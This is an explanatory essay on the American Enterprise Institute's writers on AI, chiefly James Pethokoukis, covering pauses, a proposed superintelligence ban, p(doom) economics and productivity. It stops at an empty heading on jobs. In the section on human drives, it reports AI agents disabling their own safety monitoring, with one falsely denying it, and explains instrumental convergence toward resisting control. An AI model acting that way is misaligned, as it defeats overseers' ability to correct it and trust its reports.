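# The American Enterprise Institute's writing on AI progress, risk and regulation

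## The institute, its writers on AI and their case for progress

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. that favors private enterprise and limited government. A group of New York businessmen founded it in 1938 as the American Enterprise Association. According to Ballotpedia's *American Enterprise Institute*, the association moved to Washington in 1943, began writing short surveys of about 50 congressional bills a year, and took its present name in 1962. In the late 1970s and early 1980s it became a center for supply-side economists, who believe tax cuts increase growth. More than twenty of its staff later held posts in George W. Bush's administration or served on its panels.

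The American Enterprise Institute's *Support AEI* page states that the organization takes no institutional positions and no money from any government. Individuals, foundations and corporations pay for its work, which cost about $73 million in 2025. After the writer Julius Krein alleged that AEI had held a staff meeting on whether it was still conservative, Keller (2023), the institute's spokesperson, restated that its scholars are free to disagree with management and with each other. AEI therefore has no position on AI, but most of its writers on the subject favor faster development and doubt forecasts of catastrophe. That lean can be explained by AEI hiring people who trust markets, without any official position.

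### The technology center and its writers

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) set up its Center for Technology, Science, and Energy in 2024. It lists M. Anthony Mills, who studies the government's role in science and the role of experts in a democracy, as the center's director. In its mission statement, on AEI's *About Us* page, the center promises to take concerns about new technology seriously "without falling into populism and doomerism." Critics use "doomer" for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Populism here means politics, on the right or left, that treats large companies and educated elites as the enemy of ordinary people. AEI's writers argue against one of these two camps in much of their work on AI.

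The center's own reports are less optimistic about AI than that might suggest. One from January 2025, listed in the American Enterprise Institute's *Research Archive*, compared a regulation drafted by a generative AI model with the rule the Department of Transportation issued. It found that the model gave too much weight to the number of commenters on one side, and its title describes AI-written regulation as "Not Ready for Prime Time (Yet)." Another report, based on a 2023 survey of 31 countries, found that people in rich Western economies view AI less favorably than people in emerging economies.

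James Pethokoukis is the best known of the writers. *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis* (Lindsey, 2024), an interview for the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, covers his life and career. Pethokoukis was born in 1967 and grew up in a working-class Chicago suburb. He covered technology stocks for *Investor's Business Daily* as the internet boom began, moved on to *U.S. News & World Report*, CNBC and Reuters, and joined AEI in 2011. He is now a senior fellow and writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*. The internet years had a lasting effect on him because he saw up close what looked like the return of fast growth, and then saw it stall.

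His colleagues cover different policy questions. Bronwyn Howell, whom the institute introduced on a podcast as a nonresident senior fellow, writes on how governments regulate under uncertainty and teaches at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow according to PYMNTS, works on AI regulation and the political economy of technology. Brent Orrell, whom Lawfare lists as a senior fellow, covers AI and the future of work. Mark Jamison and Shane Tews write about technology regulation, and Ryan Fedasiuk writes about competition with China.

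### *The Conservative Futurist*

Pethokoukis's enthusiasm for AI comes from his view of the last half century, which he set out in *The Conservative Futurist* (2023). American productivity, the output of an hour's work, rose quickly after the Second World War, and living standards rose with it. Productivity growth slowed around 1973, a break he calls the Great Downshift, and it stayed slow except for a few good years during the internet boom.

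In his account, some of the causes were outside anyone's control. By the 1970s every factory had electricity and nearly everything that could use an engine had one, so the great inventions of the past had little more to add. Other causes were choices. *Accelerating to Where?*, Robert Bellafiore's long review in the technology and society journal *The New Atlantis* (Winter 2024), lists rules that made it hard to build reactors, high-speed rail, supersonic aircraft and city housing, and the spread of thinking based on the precautionary principle. A September 2024 report in AEI's archive defines this as the principle that governments should strictly regulate the release of a new technology when scientists cannot tell what it will do and the damage could be serious or irreversible.

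Pethokoukis told Lindsey that the deep question is why the slowdown lasted so long. He partly blames a popular culture that stopped imagining good futures. When a technology arrives that might solve many problems, journalists illustrate the story with a killer robot.

The slowdown is well documented, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from choices, the only part policy can undo. Productivity growth fell across most of the rich world after 1973, including in France, which Pethokoukis credits with handling nuclear power better than the United States did. A slump that widespread suggests that the exhaustion of earlier inventions mattered more than American zoning boards or environmental reviews. Those may still have contributed, but the pattern suggests that a country could fix its permitting laws and still grow slowly.

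AI matters so much to the argument because it could be a new general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and changes how many kinds of work are done. Such a technology might raise growth as electricity did, which easier permits cannot do. Pethokoukis began the book in 2020 as a lament, under the working title *Lost Future*. Then SpaceX's progress, the first gene-editing cures on their way through approval and above all the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 persuaded him that the country could still regain the future he was describing. He told Lindsey that he had lived nearly his whole life in the stagnation and now saw a possible way to innovate out of it.

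Pethokoukis's remedies don't fit neatly with either party. Lindsey read him a list of his heresies as a conservative, which included doubling government research spending, more immigration, denser cities and perhaps a basic income or wage subsidies. According to the book, total American research spending is about 3 percent of GDP, the same as during the space race, but the government's share has dropped considerably. Pethokoukis goes well beyond deregulation, since he wants the state to do more science as well as obstruct less building. He admits that politicians on the right never made much effort to reduce that obstruction.

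### Up Wing and Down Wing

Pethokoukis thinks the divide that matters for America's future is between "Up Wing" and "Down Wing", and that it cuts across left and right. He took the terms from F. M. Esfandiary, a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body). Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, published *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* in 1973. Pethokoukis says he is not a transhumanist himself.

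In the book, being Up Wing means having a "solution-oriented future optimism," based on the belief that fast growth, powered by new technology, can fix society's large problems. Down Wing "is about accepting limits, even yearning for them." When he explained the terms to Lindsey, though, he described Down Wing people as those who think a technology's risks are too great and that humanity lacks the wisdom to handle it. The book's definition describes a temperament, while the one he gave Lindsey describes a judgment about risk that a person of any temperament could reach and that could be correct.

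The two usually go together, so the difference does no harm. It matters for someone who wants more nuclear reactors, welcomes gene editing, and would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. This person believes that technology-driven growth solves big problems, and so counts as Up Wing. They also think one technology is too dangerous to build, which makes them Down Wing about AI on the spoken definition, even though they don't yearn for limits in general.

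Pethokoukis had hoped to work with the "abundance" movement, which is strongest on the center left and wants to clear away the rules that block housing and clean energy. In 2024 he told Lindsey, of its early advocates, that you have to take your friends where you can find them. By September 2026 some people in the movement were calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) described such calls as inevitable and attributed them to an aversion, present across the political spectrum, to the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy.

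Some supporters of a ban may be averse to risk and disruption in general, but a person who would happily live next to a reactor probably isn't. Someone with that aversion would apply the precautionary principle generally and would have blocked the reactor too. The person in the hard case applies it only to one harm, which they think nobody could reverse. Whether they are right depends on how likely that harm is, and knowing which wing they belong to doesn't help estimate that.

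Pethokoukis's comparison with nuclear power is more useful as a historical warning. Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s also thought they were making an exception for a uniquely dangerous technology. Pethokoukis argues that they were wrong, and that the country lost decades in which it could have solved much of the climate problem. Anyone who says AI is different should know that history. It is a reason to ask for good evidence of the danger, but that evidence still has to be examined when someone presents it.

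### The quarrel among conservatives

In a review for The New Atlantis, Bellafiore calls many of Pethokoukis's proposals sensible and says America would be stronger for adopting them, but objects to the word "conservative" and to what the book leaves out. Bellafiore argues that curing diseases and building houses are fine goals, but that an Obama voter can hold them as easily as a Romney voter. In Bellafiore's view, a conservative futurism would look to the past for guidance on what to build and what to keep, while Pethokoukis treats looking back as something to escape.

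Bellafiore's more serious objection is that "one can't hurry to one's destination until one knows what it is," and choosing a destination is a political decision in which some people will lose. New technology creates more of these conflicts because it changes the society that has to govern it. Bellafiore lists some that the book passes over: surveillance by states or companies, AI-generated pornography, artificial wombs and extreme life extension. Faster growth means society has to decide these questions sooner, but it doesn't answer any of them.

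Pethokoukis comes closest to a reply in the interview with Lindsey, where he says he doesn't want a "department of the future" in Washington planning where the country should go. He wants a good future to emerge from everybody's decisions, with the government doing the things it can do well. This is a strong answer for flying taxis or new cities, because a company can build an air taxi without everyone agreeing on where the country should go, and people who dislike it don't have to use it. The answer is much weaker for technologies that nobody can opt out of, such as mass surveillance or, if it is as dangerous as its opponents fear, superintelligence. Somebody has to make those decisions for everyone, and Bellafiore says the book wishes away that kind of politics.

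Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made a more populist attack in a September 2025 speech to a nationalist conservative conference in Washington. Pethokoukis (2025) answered within days in *Luddite's lament*. By his account, Hawley described the AI boom as a largely transhumanist project of Silicon Valley elites that would push working people out of their jobs and end in "a caste system of a new and cruel type," with genetically perfected humans ruling the rest. Pethokoukis called the speech thoroughly Down Wing. He also cited a 2019 op-ed in which Hawley had complained that American innovation had become small and shallow, focused on smartphones and social media, and had asked for cures and space travel again. Since then, Pethokoukis pointed out, American technology companies had restored the country's ability to reach space, produced a pandemic vaccine and built AI that might help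 find cures.

This is a fair charge of inconsistency, since Hawley asked for grand technology, got some, and liked it no better. But his fear is about who ends up with the power, and a list of achievements doesn't address that, because a country capable of space travel could still have a caste system. The worry about engineered humans is also mostly about genetics, so a good answer would have to cover how people would share access to such technology, and AI would be only part of the subject.

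The dispute resumed the next summer over an essay by Gregory Conti, who teaches political science at Princeton and is an editor at large at *Compact*, a magazine that publishes critics of liberalism from both left and right. *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Conti, 2026) began with polls in which Americans' feelings about AI range mostly from ambivalence to horror, then discussed the suggestion that industry leaders' poor public relations explain the hostility. In August, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, objected to the essay, which he read as telling conservatives to oppose both existing and future AI. He introduced *Compact* by quoting the *Reason* writer Stephanie Slade, who had called it "a high-profile effort to introduce a united illiberal front."

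The magazine's position helps show what the two men disagree about, though it is little guide to whether the essay is right. Pethokoukis told Lindsey that he wants to conserve a liberal inheritance of individual rights, personal freedom and markets, and that he does not want to bring back the America of 1955. Someone who thinks that inheritance dissolved families and towns would see a technology that speeds up markets as harmful even if it worked perfectly and physically harmed nobody. No evidence about AI's safety or its effect on growth would settle the disagreement, because it is about what conservatives should protect.

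### Disagreement inside AEI

Some people at AEI share some of this unease. In June 2026 its Council on AI Ethics published *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), a long inquiry into how people can stay human in the age of AI, in The New Atlantis, the journal where Pethokoukis had been asked where he was going. Christine Rosen, an AEI senior fellow, wrote *The Extinction of Experience* (2024), a book about what people lose when screens stand between them and the world. It criticizes digital life in general, so it is a dissent from the Up Wing mood more than from any particular AI policy.

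The institute's writers differ mainly in how sure they are that AI will not cause human extinction. Yuval Levin, who directs its social, cultural and constitutional studies, discussed the danger in *DOGE and the Doomers* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), a *National Review* column published on September 21, 2026. He doubted that AI would kill everyone in the next few years but did not rule it out: "Count me dubious, but who knows?" Eight weeks later, Jim Harper did rule it out in *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us* (Harper, 2026), writing that an AI loose in the world would have "no reason or impulse to do us any harm."

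## The argument against AI doom, pauses and bans

Pethokoukis is less certain than Harper. He accepts that advanced AI may carry serious risks but argues that stopping it would still be a mistake. Between 2023 and 2026 he gave four reasons: a temporary pause would tend to become permanent, delay would deprive people of large benefits, advanced AI may reduce other dangers to humanity, and stories of AI doom wrongly give machines human drives. If the claim about drives were true, it would be reason enough not to stop AI. The other three reasons concern what people would lose by stopping, and nobody can judge whether to accept that loss without some idea of how large the risk is.

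### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, released an open letter that Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other technology leaders and researchers signed. According to Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, they urged AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

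Pethokoukis responded within days in *No to the AI Pause*, an issue of *Faster, Please!*. He took the signatories' worries at face value rather than accusing them of trying to slow down competitors. He feared that the proposal reflected the precautionary principle, which would "one day push for a permanent pause" well before AI reached artificial general intelligence, the ability to match people at nearly any intellectual task. The economist Tyler Cowen raised the same worry in *The permanent pause?* (2023), on Marginal Revolution, citing an old Washington saying that nothing in politics is as permanent as the temporary. He also asked how well the signatories expected Congress to handle the next debt-ceiling crisis, let alone AI.

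Some earlier moratoria ended quickly, while governments turned others into indefinite bans. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several that ended quickly, including the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The post calls an indefinite AI pause somewhat plausible and probably harmful on balance, so these examples weren't chosen to make the case for a pause. Whether a pause becomes permanent probably depends a lot on its design. One that expires unless Congress renews it would be much harder to make permanent than one with no stated condition for ending, but Pethokoukis's newsletter doesn't distinguish between them.

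Pethokoukis had written earlier that week that generative AI might hugely increase American productivity growth and end the half-century slowdown. To illustrate the harm a pause could do, he asked how the pandemic would have gone if somebody had paused mRNA research in the late 2010s, and whether a 1930s pause in atomic weapons research might have kept the Pacific war going into 1946. The two examples support different conclusions. Hardly anyone thought mRNA vaccines could end the human race, so pausing that research would not have made humanity safer from extinction. Atomic research did produce a weapon that might end the human race, and two years after writing the article, Pethokoukis listed nuclear threats among the dangers to humanity's future.

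Brent Orrell of AEI made a more practical case that April with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution. *Stop the AI Pause* (American Enterprise Institute, 2023), which R Street also published, draws on their work for a U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission on AI. At the Cleveland Clinic they had heard about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and they warned that a pause might delay or forfeit such advances. But they described the letter as a call to freeze "deployment and research" on AI. The signatories had asked for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, so a hospital could have kept using and improving its stroke detector during the pause.

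The benefits lost to delay are therefore a strong objection to a pause only if it is permanent, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that a six-month pause would become permanent. Orrell and his coauthors preferred to rely on existing law and to write new rules as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise." That is sensible for biased lending software or a faulty medical device, where courts and regulators can act after the first people are harmed, but it doesn't help with human extinction, which would leave nobody to respond.

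### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Thierer and his R Street colleague Nicholas Thielman oppose the bill in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026). They say it would also pause AI development for an indeterminate period, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and set prison terms of up to 20 years for certain violations.

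Pethokoukis dismissed calls for a permanent ban in his post on the abundance movement, around the time the bill appeared. Two weeks later, in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, Pethokoukis (2026) compared the bill to the commandment against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He recommended Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* instead, where each crisis looks fatal but deeper forces are already carrying civilization toward recovery, and the greater threat is that frightened people will make rash mistakes. He also cited a *Politico* poll that found 63 percent of Americans think AI could one day destroy humanity.

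The bill partly bears out what he feared in 2023, because Congress now has before it a pause with no fixed end. But this pause did not begin as a temporary one. The laboratories never took the six-month pause, and the ban's sponsors are openly asking for permanence. The Asimov comparison has a bigger problem, because Asimov's hero has worked out mathematically that civilization will recover, which makes keeping one's nerve the right policy in the novels. Nobody has done that calculation for AI, and the two sides are arguing over whether this crisis will end well.

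In the same essay, Pethokoukis wrote that advanced AI can speed up the economy even without progress toward beyond-human intelligence. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would preserve many of the gains he cares about, and his complaint about lost benefits applies mainly to the bill's broader pause.

### The economics of p(doom)

Pethokoukis dealt most directly with the size of the risk in a March 2025 newsletter, *The economics of AI apocalypse* (Pethokoukis, 2025), which answered *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025). The term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner collected estimates ranging from 0 percent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to almost 100 percent, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. Geoffrey Hinton,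 also an AI pioneer, estimated about 50 percent. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10 to 25 percent.

Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four probabilities. The first, p₁, is that "transformative" AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Then p₂ is the chance that such AI takes over the most important decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p₄ the chance that its goals start out right but nobody can correct them when circumstances change. Together they give

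p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone who puts each of these at one half gets about 19 percent. The paper gives no estimate of its own. It examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. In its main case, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year if AI never takes over and by 30 percent a year if AI takes over with good goals. If AI takes over with bad goals, everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future wellbeing by 3 percent a year.

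The risk the planner accepts depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a value of 2, which Growiec and Prettner called realistic, the planner accepts a risk of only about 1 in 100,000. Pethokoukis concluded that some AI worriers, despite their calm talk of guardrails, want to end AI development: "Full stop. Shut it down. Move on." The model supports that reading for transformative AI, which the planner would avoid in nearly all scenarios, but Growiec and Prettner recommend a large increase in spending on safety research.

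Pethokoukis mainly replied that the conclusions rest on assumptions nobody can prove and that slightly different assumptions would lead to different recommendations, though he didn't work through an example.

Suppose life at today's consumption is worth 6 units of utility and death is worth 0. Suppose also that AI will either permanently raise everyone's consumption tenfold or kill everyone immediately. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's.

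- With logarithmic utility (risk aversion of 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and utility is 6 + ln c. The good outcome is worth about 8.3. The gamble breaks even when (1 − p) × 8.3 = 6, an extinction risk of about 28 percent.
- With risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which never passes 7 however rich people become. The good outcome is worth 6.9 and the break-even risk is about 13 percent. Infinite wealth would raise that only to about 14 percent.

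The 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, roughly six times consumption per person. In his example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, society should run it for 40 years, accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. This is lower than the 13 percent in the invented gamble because Jones lets society stop as soon as further growth isn't worth the added danger, while the gamble is all or nothing. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society should never start, even with logarithmic utility.

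Jones and Growiec and Prettner can all use a risk aversion of 2 and still get thresholds that differ by a factor of thousands, because they set the zero point for utility differently. Growiec and Prettner give life at bare subsistence a utility of zero, and their results correspond to people today consuming about 47,000 times subsistence. On that scale, life today already has a utility of 0.99998 out of a possible 1, so AI can add almost nothing.

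This implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones's evidence suggests about six. The figure of 47,000 is close to an American's annual consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. If subsistence were $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk in their model would be a little over 1 percent.

| Model | Relative risk aversion | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
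|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 | 6 | 28% |
| Invented example | 2 | 6 | 13% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1 | about 11 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 2026 revision | 1.5 | about 430 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 2025 | 2 | about 47,000 | about 0.001% |

In an April 2026 revision, Growiec and Prettner lowered their baseline risk aversion from 2 to 1.5, and the acceptable risk rose about 240-fold. This strongly supports Pethokoukis's complaint.

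Still, more reasonable assumptions don't by themselves justify going ahead. A threshold of 13 percent is within the range of risk estimates that the heads of the leading AI companies have given, and far below Hinton's. Going ahead is justified under almost all of these assumptions for someone who agrees with LeCun, but under none of them for someone who agrees with Hinton. The disagreement is mostly about p(doom), which a growth model can't estimate.

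In the invented example, at a 3 percent discount rate, delaying the tenfold gain by six months is worthwhile if it removes an extinction risk of about 0.4 percent with logarithmic utility, or 0.2 percent with risk aversion of 2. A ten-year delay would have to remove about 7 percent or 3 percent, respectively. These thresholds are low for anyone who takes the AI companies' own numbers seriously. But whether a pause would reduce the risk at all depends on what researchers did with the time and whether other countries paused too.

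Pethokoukis also reported that even a society much less worried about risk would sacrifice over 90 percent of its consumption to avoid extinction. That figure is less absurd than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year. For example, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption each year, and people would return to today's living standards in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner themselves make this growth easy to overlook by converting one of these figures into a share of America's GDP in 2023.

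### Dangers that AI might reduce

Pethokoukis also finds the paper too dismissive of the dangers people face without advanced AI, such as climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, which AI might help address. Jones makes a stronger version of this point. Extra consumption is worth less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. If AI doubled the remaining years of someone who valued every year equally, and changed nothing else, that person would break even at a 50 percent risk of immediate death, whatever their risk aversion. Jones finds that large cuts in mortality can make large existential risks bearable even when society gives the distant future a lot of weight.

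The numbers are less favorable to AI on extinction risk than on cancer deaths. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with roughly 10 percentage points from AI. That leaves under 7 points for everything else, so even an AI that eliminated every other danger would add more risk than it removed. In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the total risk at only 5 percent, but they also attributed most of it to AI. AI could also make the other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

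Pethokoukis can reply that Ord and the forecasters overestimate the risk from AI. He may be right, but then the argument works only for people who already think that risk is small.

### Whether doom requires human drives

Pethokoukis's "deeper critique" is that safety researchers too often treat AI as an autonomous agent with an instinct for self-preservation. He takes it from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error." Andreessen argued that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build and own, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

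Andreessen is right that AI did not evolve, but that doesn't mean it can't resist control. Growiec and Prettner write that a takeover requires no consciousness or hostility, only a conflict between the system's objectives and people's. They rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that almost any open-ended goal gives a system reason to keep running, acquire resources and stop anyone from changing the goal, because each of these helps it achieve the goal. A chess program has no instinct to protect its queen, but it does so because losing the queen makes winning less likely.

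Andreessen also complained that believers in AI doom offer no testable hypothesis. That was a reasonable challenge in 2023, but one part of the theory has since become testable, namely whether AI agents interfere with human oversight without being told to. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, an agent pushing too hard to finish its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

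Over-persistence would be the reassuring explanation, but it is also close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. An agent trying to finish a job removed something in its way, without needing a will to live. These cases suggest that an ordinary task can give an AI a reason to get around human controls, even if Harper is right that AI has no impulse to harm people.

They fall far short of extinction, and they show no sign of an agent trying to hurt anyone or pursuing its own plan over months. A catastrophe would also require an AI able to defeat people trying to stop it.

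METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, addressed that last point in an October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The review supports Pethokoukis in that outside evaluators with no stake in optimism also think the current danger is low. But AI models, unlike a toaster, may not be as safe next year. If METR is right, today's models are safe largely because of what they can't yet do, and AI companies are working to make them more capable.

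### A moonshot for safety

Pethokoukis concedes more at the end of his newsletter on the paper than at the start. He expects AI to outpace both corporate governance and government regulation. He thinks the most practical use of Growiec and Prettner's work is to support some increase in safety research, and he writes that "a federally funded moonshot on AI safety might be warranted," an idea he had raised in *The Conservative Futurist*. Until then, he would proceed carefully, adjust as needed and keep learning.

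He doesn't say how large the moonshot should be, but he summarizes a later paper in which Jones argues that governments should spend at least 1 percent of economic output a year on reducing AI's existential risk, and that the ideal is nearer 16 percent under some assumptions. Jones estimates that countries in effect gave up about 4 percent of output to fight COVID-19. One percent of American output is now roughly $300 billion. According to Growiec and Prettner, the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, a figure that has surely grown since.

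The moonshot fits badly with the argument he borrowed from Andreessen, that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Anyone who wants a national research program to make AI safe must think the danger is at least possible. The moonshot fits much better with his economic argument, because safety research could lower the risk without giving up the growth. But if AI does outpace every attempt to govern it, the systems might arrive before the research meant to make them safe is finished. The original purpose of the pause was to buy time for that research.

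## The argument that AI will change the economy gradually

Pethokoukis expects AI to outpace the companies and governments that try to control it, but to transform the economy much more slowly. He calls AI a powerful general-purpose technology, but writes in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* that most businesses are still "in the stage of trying to make it operationally productive" (Pethokoukis 2026). He sees the same stage throughout the history of economic progress. If he is right, growth and job losses will both come later than AI's abilities alone would suggest.

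### Why electric factories took so long

His colleague Will Rinehart explained the mechanism more fully to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In his testimony, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), he compared AI to the electrification of factories. American manufacturers began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but it overtook steam only around 1920, and the switch wasn't complete until the 1940s. A steam factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came when firms learned to rearrange the whole factory.

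Tractors also spread slowly because the early machines suited only some kinds of farming. Farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted them in the 1920s, but tractors took two more decades to become common in the Corn Belt. This is mostly not a problem for chatbots, since one model can already draft contracts and write code, but it is still a problem for robots. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The Robotics Bottleneck*, thinks the deployment of humanoid robots is at a very early stage.

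Rinehart suggested that policymakers ask whether firms can add AI to their existing processes or have to redesign them, as they did for electricity. That history is a good reason to expect a delay, but the length of the delay can't be reliably estimated from it. AI differs from electricity in two ways that should make the wait shorter. Office workers can use AI on computers they already have, so firms don't need to build new plants first. An AI agent can also write the software that connects it to a firm's records, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory. Pethokoukis allows for some of this in *AI at the Ground-Level for Business* (Pethokoukis, 2026). He expects established firms to learn, new firms to use AI well from the start, and the process to get easier as the technology improves, though "patience is still required."

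### From faster tasks to faster firms

Rinehart's testimony reviews many experiments in which AI made people faster at particular tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average, and novice and less skilled agents resolved about 34 percent more. In three randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, software developers with an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks.

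A smaller trial found the opposite. AI made sixteen experienced programmers 19 percent slower across 246 tasks, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. They used tools from early 2025, which today's models far surpass, so the measured slowdown is out of date. But their mistake is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

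The most useful experiment for the argument about reorganization covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Those who used an AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email and finished shared documents faster, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. Rinehart points out that the changes came in tasks that workers controlled themselves. A weekly meeting isn't such a task, because one person can't cancel it.

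The part of a job that AI leaves unchanged limits how much AI can raise output per hour. As an invented example, suppose a contract takes ten hours of work, six for drafting and four for review and negotiation. If AI makes drafting instantaneous and changes nothing else, each contract takes four hours. Output per hour rises by a factor of 10/4 = 2.5, and further improvement in drafting can't raise it more. In general, if AI takes over a share s of the time, output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 10 when s is 90 percent and 100 when s is 99 percent.

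Even the 2.5-fold increase depends on the firm reorganizing. If a junior lawyer did the drafting and a partner who is already fully busy does the review, the firm finishes no more contracts than before. It can teach the junior lawyer to review, but then it needs customers for up to 2.5 times as many contracts. Or it can let the junior lawyer go, which eliminates 60 percent of the hours. The same technical change can therefore produce a lot of growth or a lot of job loss, depending largely on how much more of the product people want.

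A 2.5-fold rise is also very large. If every job in the economy changed this way over 40 years, that alone would raise productivity by about 2.3 percent a year. If the change took 20 years, the rate would be 4.7 percent, and if it took five, 20 percent. Bottlenecks limit how far productivity can rise, but only slow adoption makes the rise gradual, so Pethokoukis's argument for gradual change depends on both.

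### What the productivity figures show

So far AI use does look limited. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, was not surprised that a Federal Reserve staff paper gave AI little or no role in the recent upturn in American productivity growth, but he expects that to change. The paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), examined investment, adoption, prices, jobs and output. It found that businesses are adopting AI quickly but that most still use it lightly or not at all, and that productivity growth had mostly picked up before generative AI spread. Carollo, Crane and colleagues nonetheless think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

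Overall productivity growth doesn't look like a boom either. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, compared with roughly 3 percent a year in the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

Carl Benedikt Frey is more pessimistic than Pethokoukis and thinks the country would be lucky if AI matched even that boom. He prefers a San Francisco Fed measure of productivity that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. On that measure, productivity grew by 0.2 percent over a year. The headline rate of 1.8 percent covers a single quarter, so the gap isn't all due to the adjustment, but 0.2 percent is very low for an economy that AI is supposed to be transforming.

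The best evidence that AI has begun to change the economy comes from the information sector. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software companies, which were among the first to adopt AI, so a gradual spread would probably show up there first. But it also includes companies that sell AI. Carollo and colleagues found that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, so some of the growth may come from making AI rather than using it.

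Pethokoukis expects that when AI does raise productivity, businesses will be eager to say so, but they already are. St. Louis Fed researchers went through 490,000 earnings calls (Lichtenberg, *Fed study*, 2026), and the bank's *AI and Productivity* (2026) describes firms increasingly mentioning AI when they discuss productivity, even though its effects aren't clear in the aggregate data. Executives have good reasons to tell investors that an expensive purchase is working, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of when the gains arrive.

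### Jobs, and an economy that doesn't need workers

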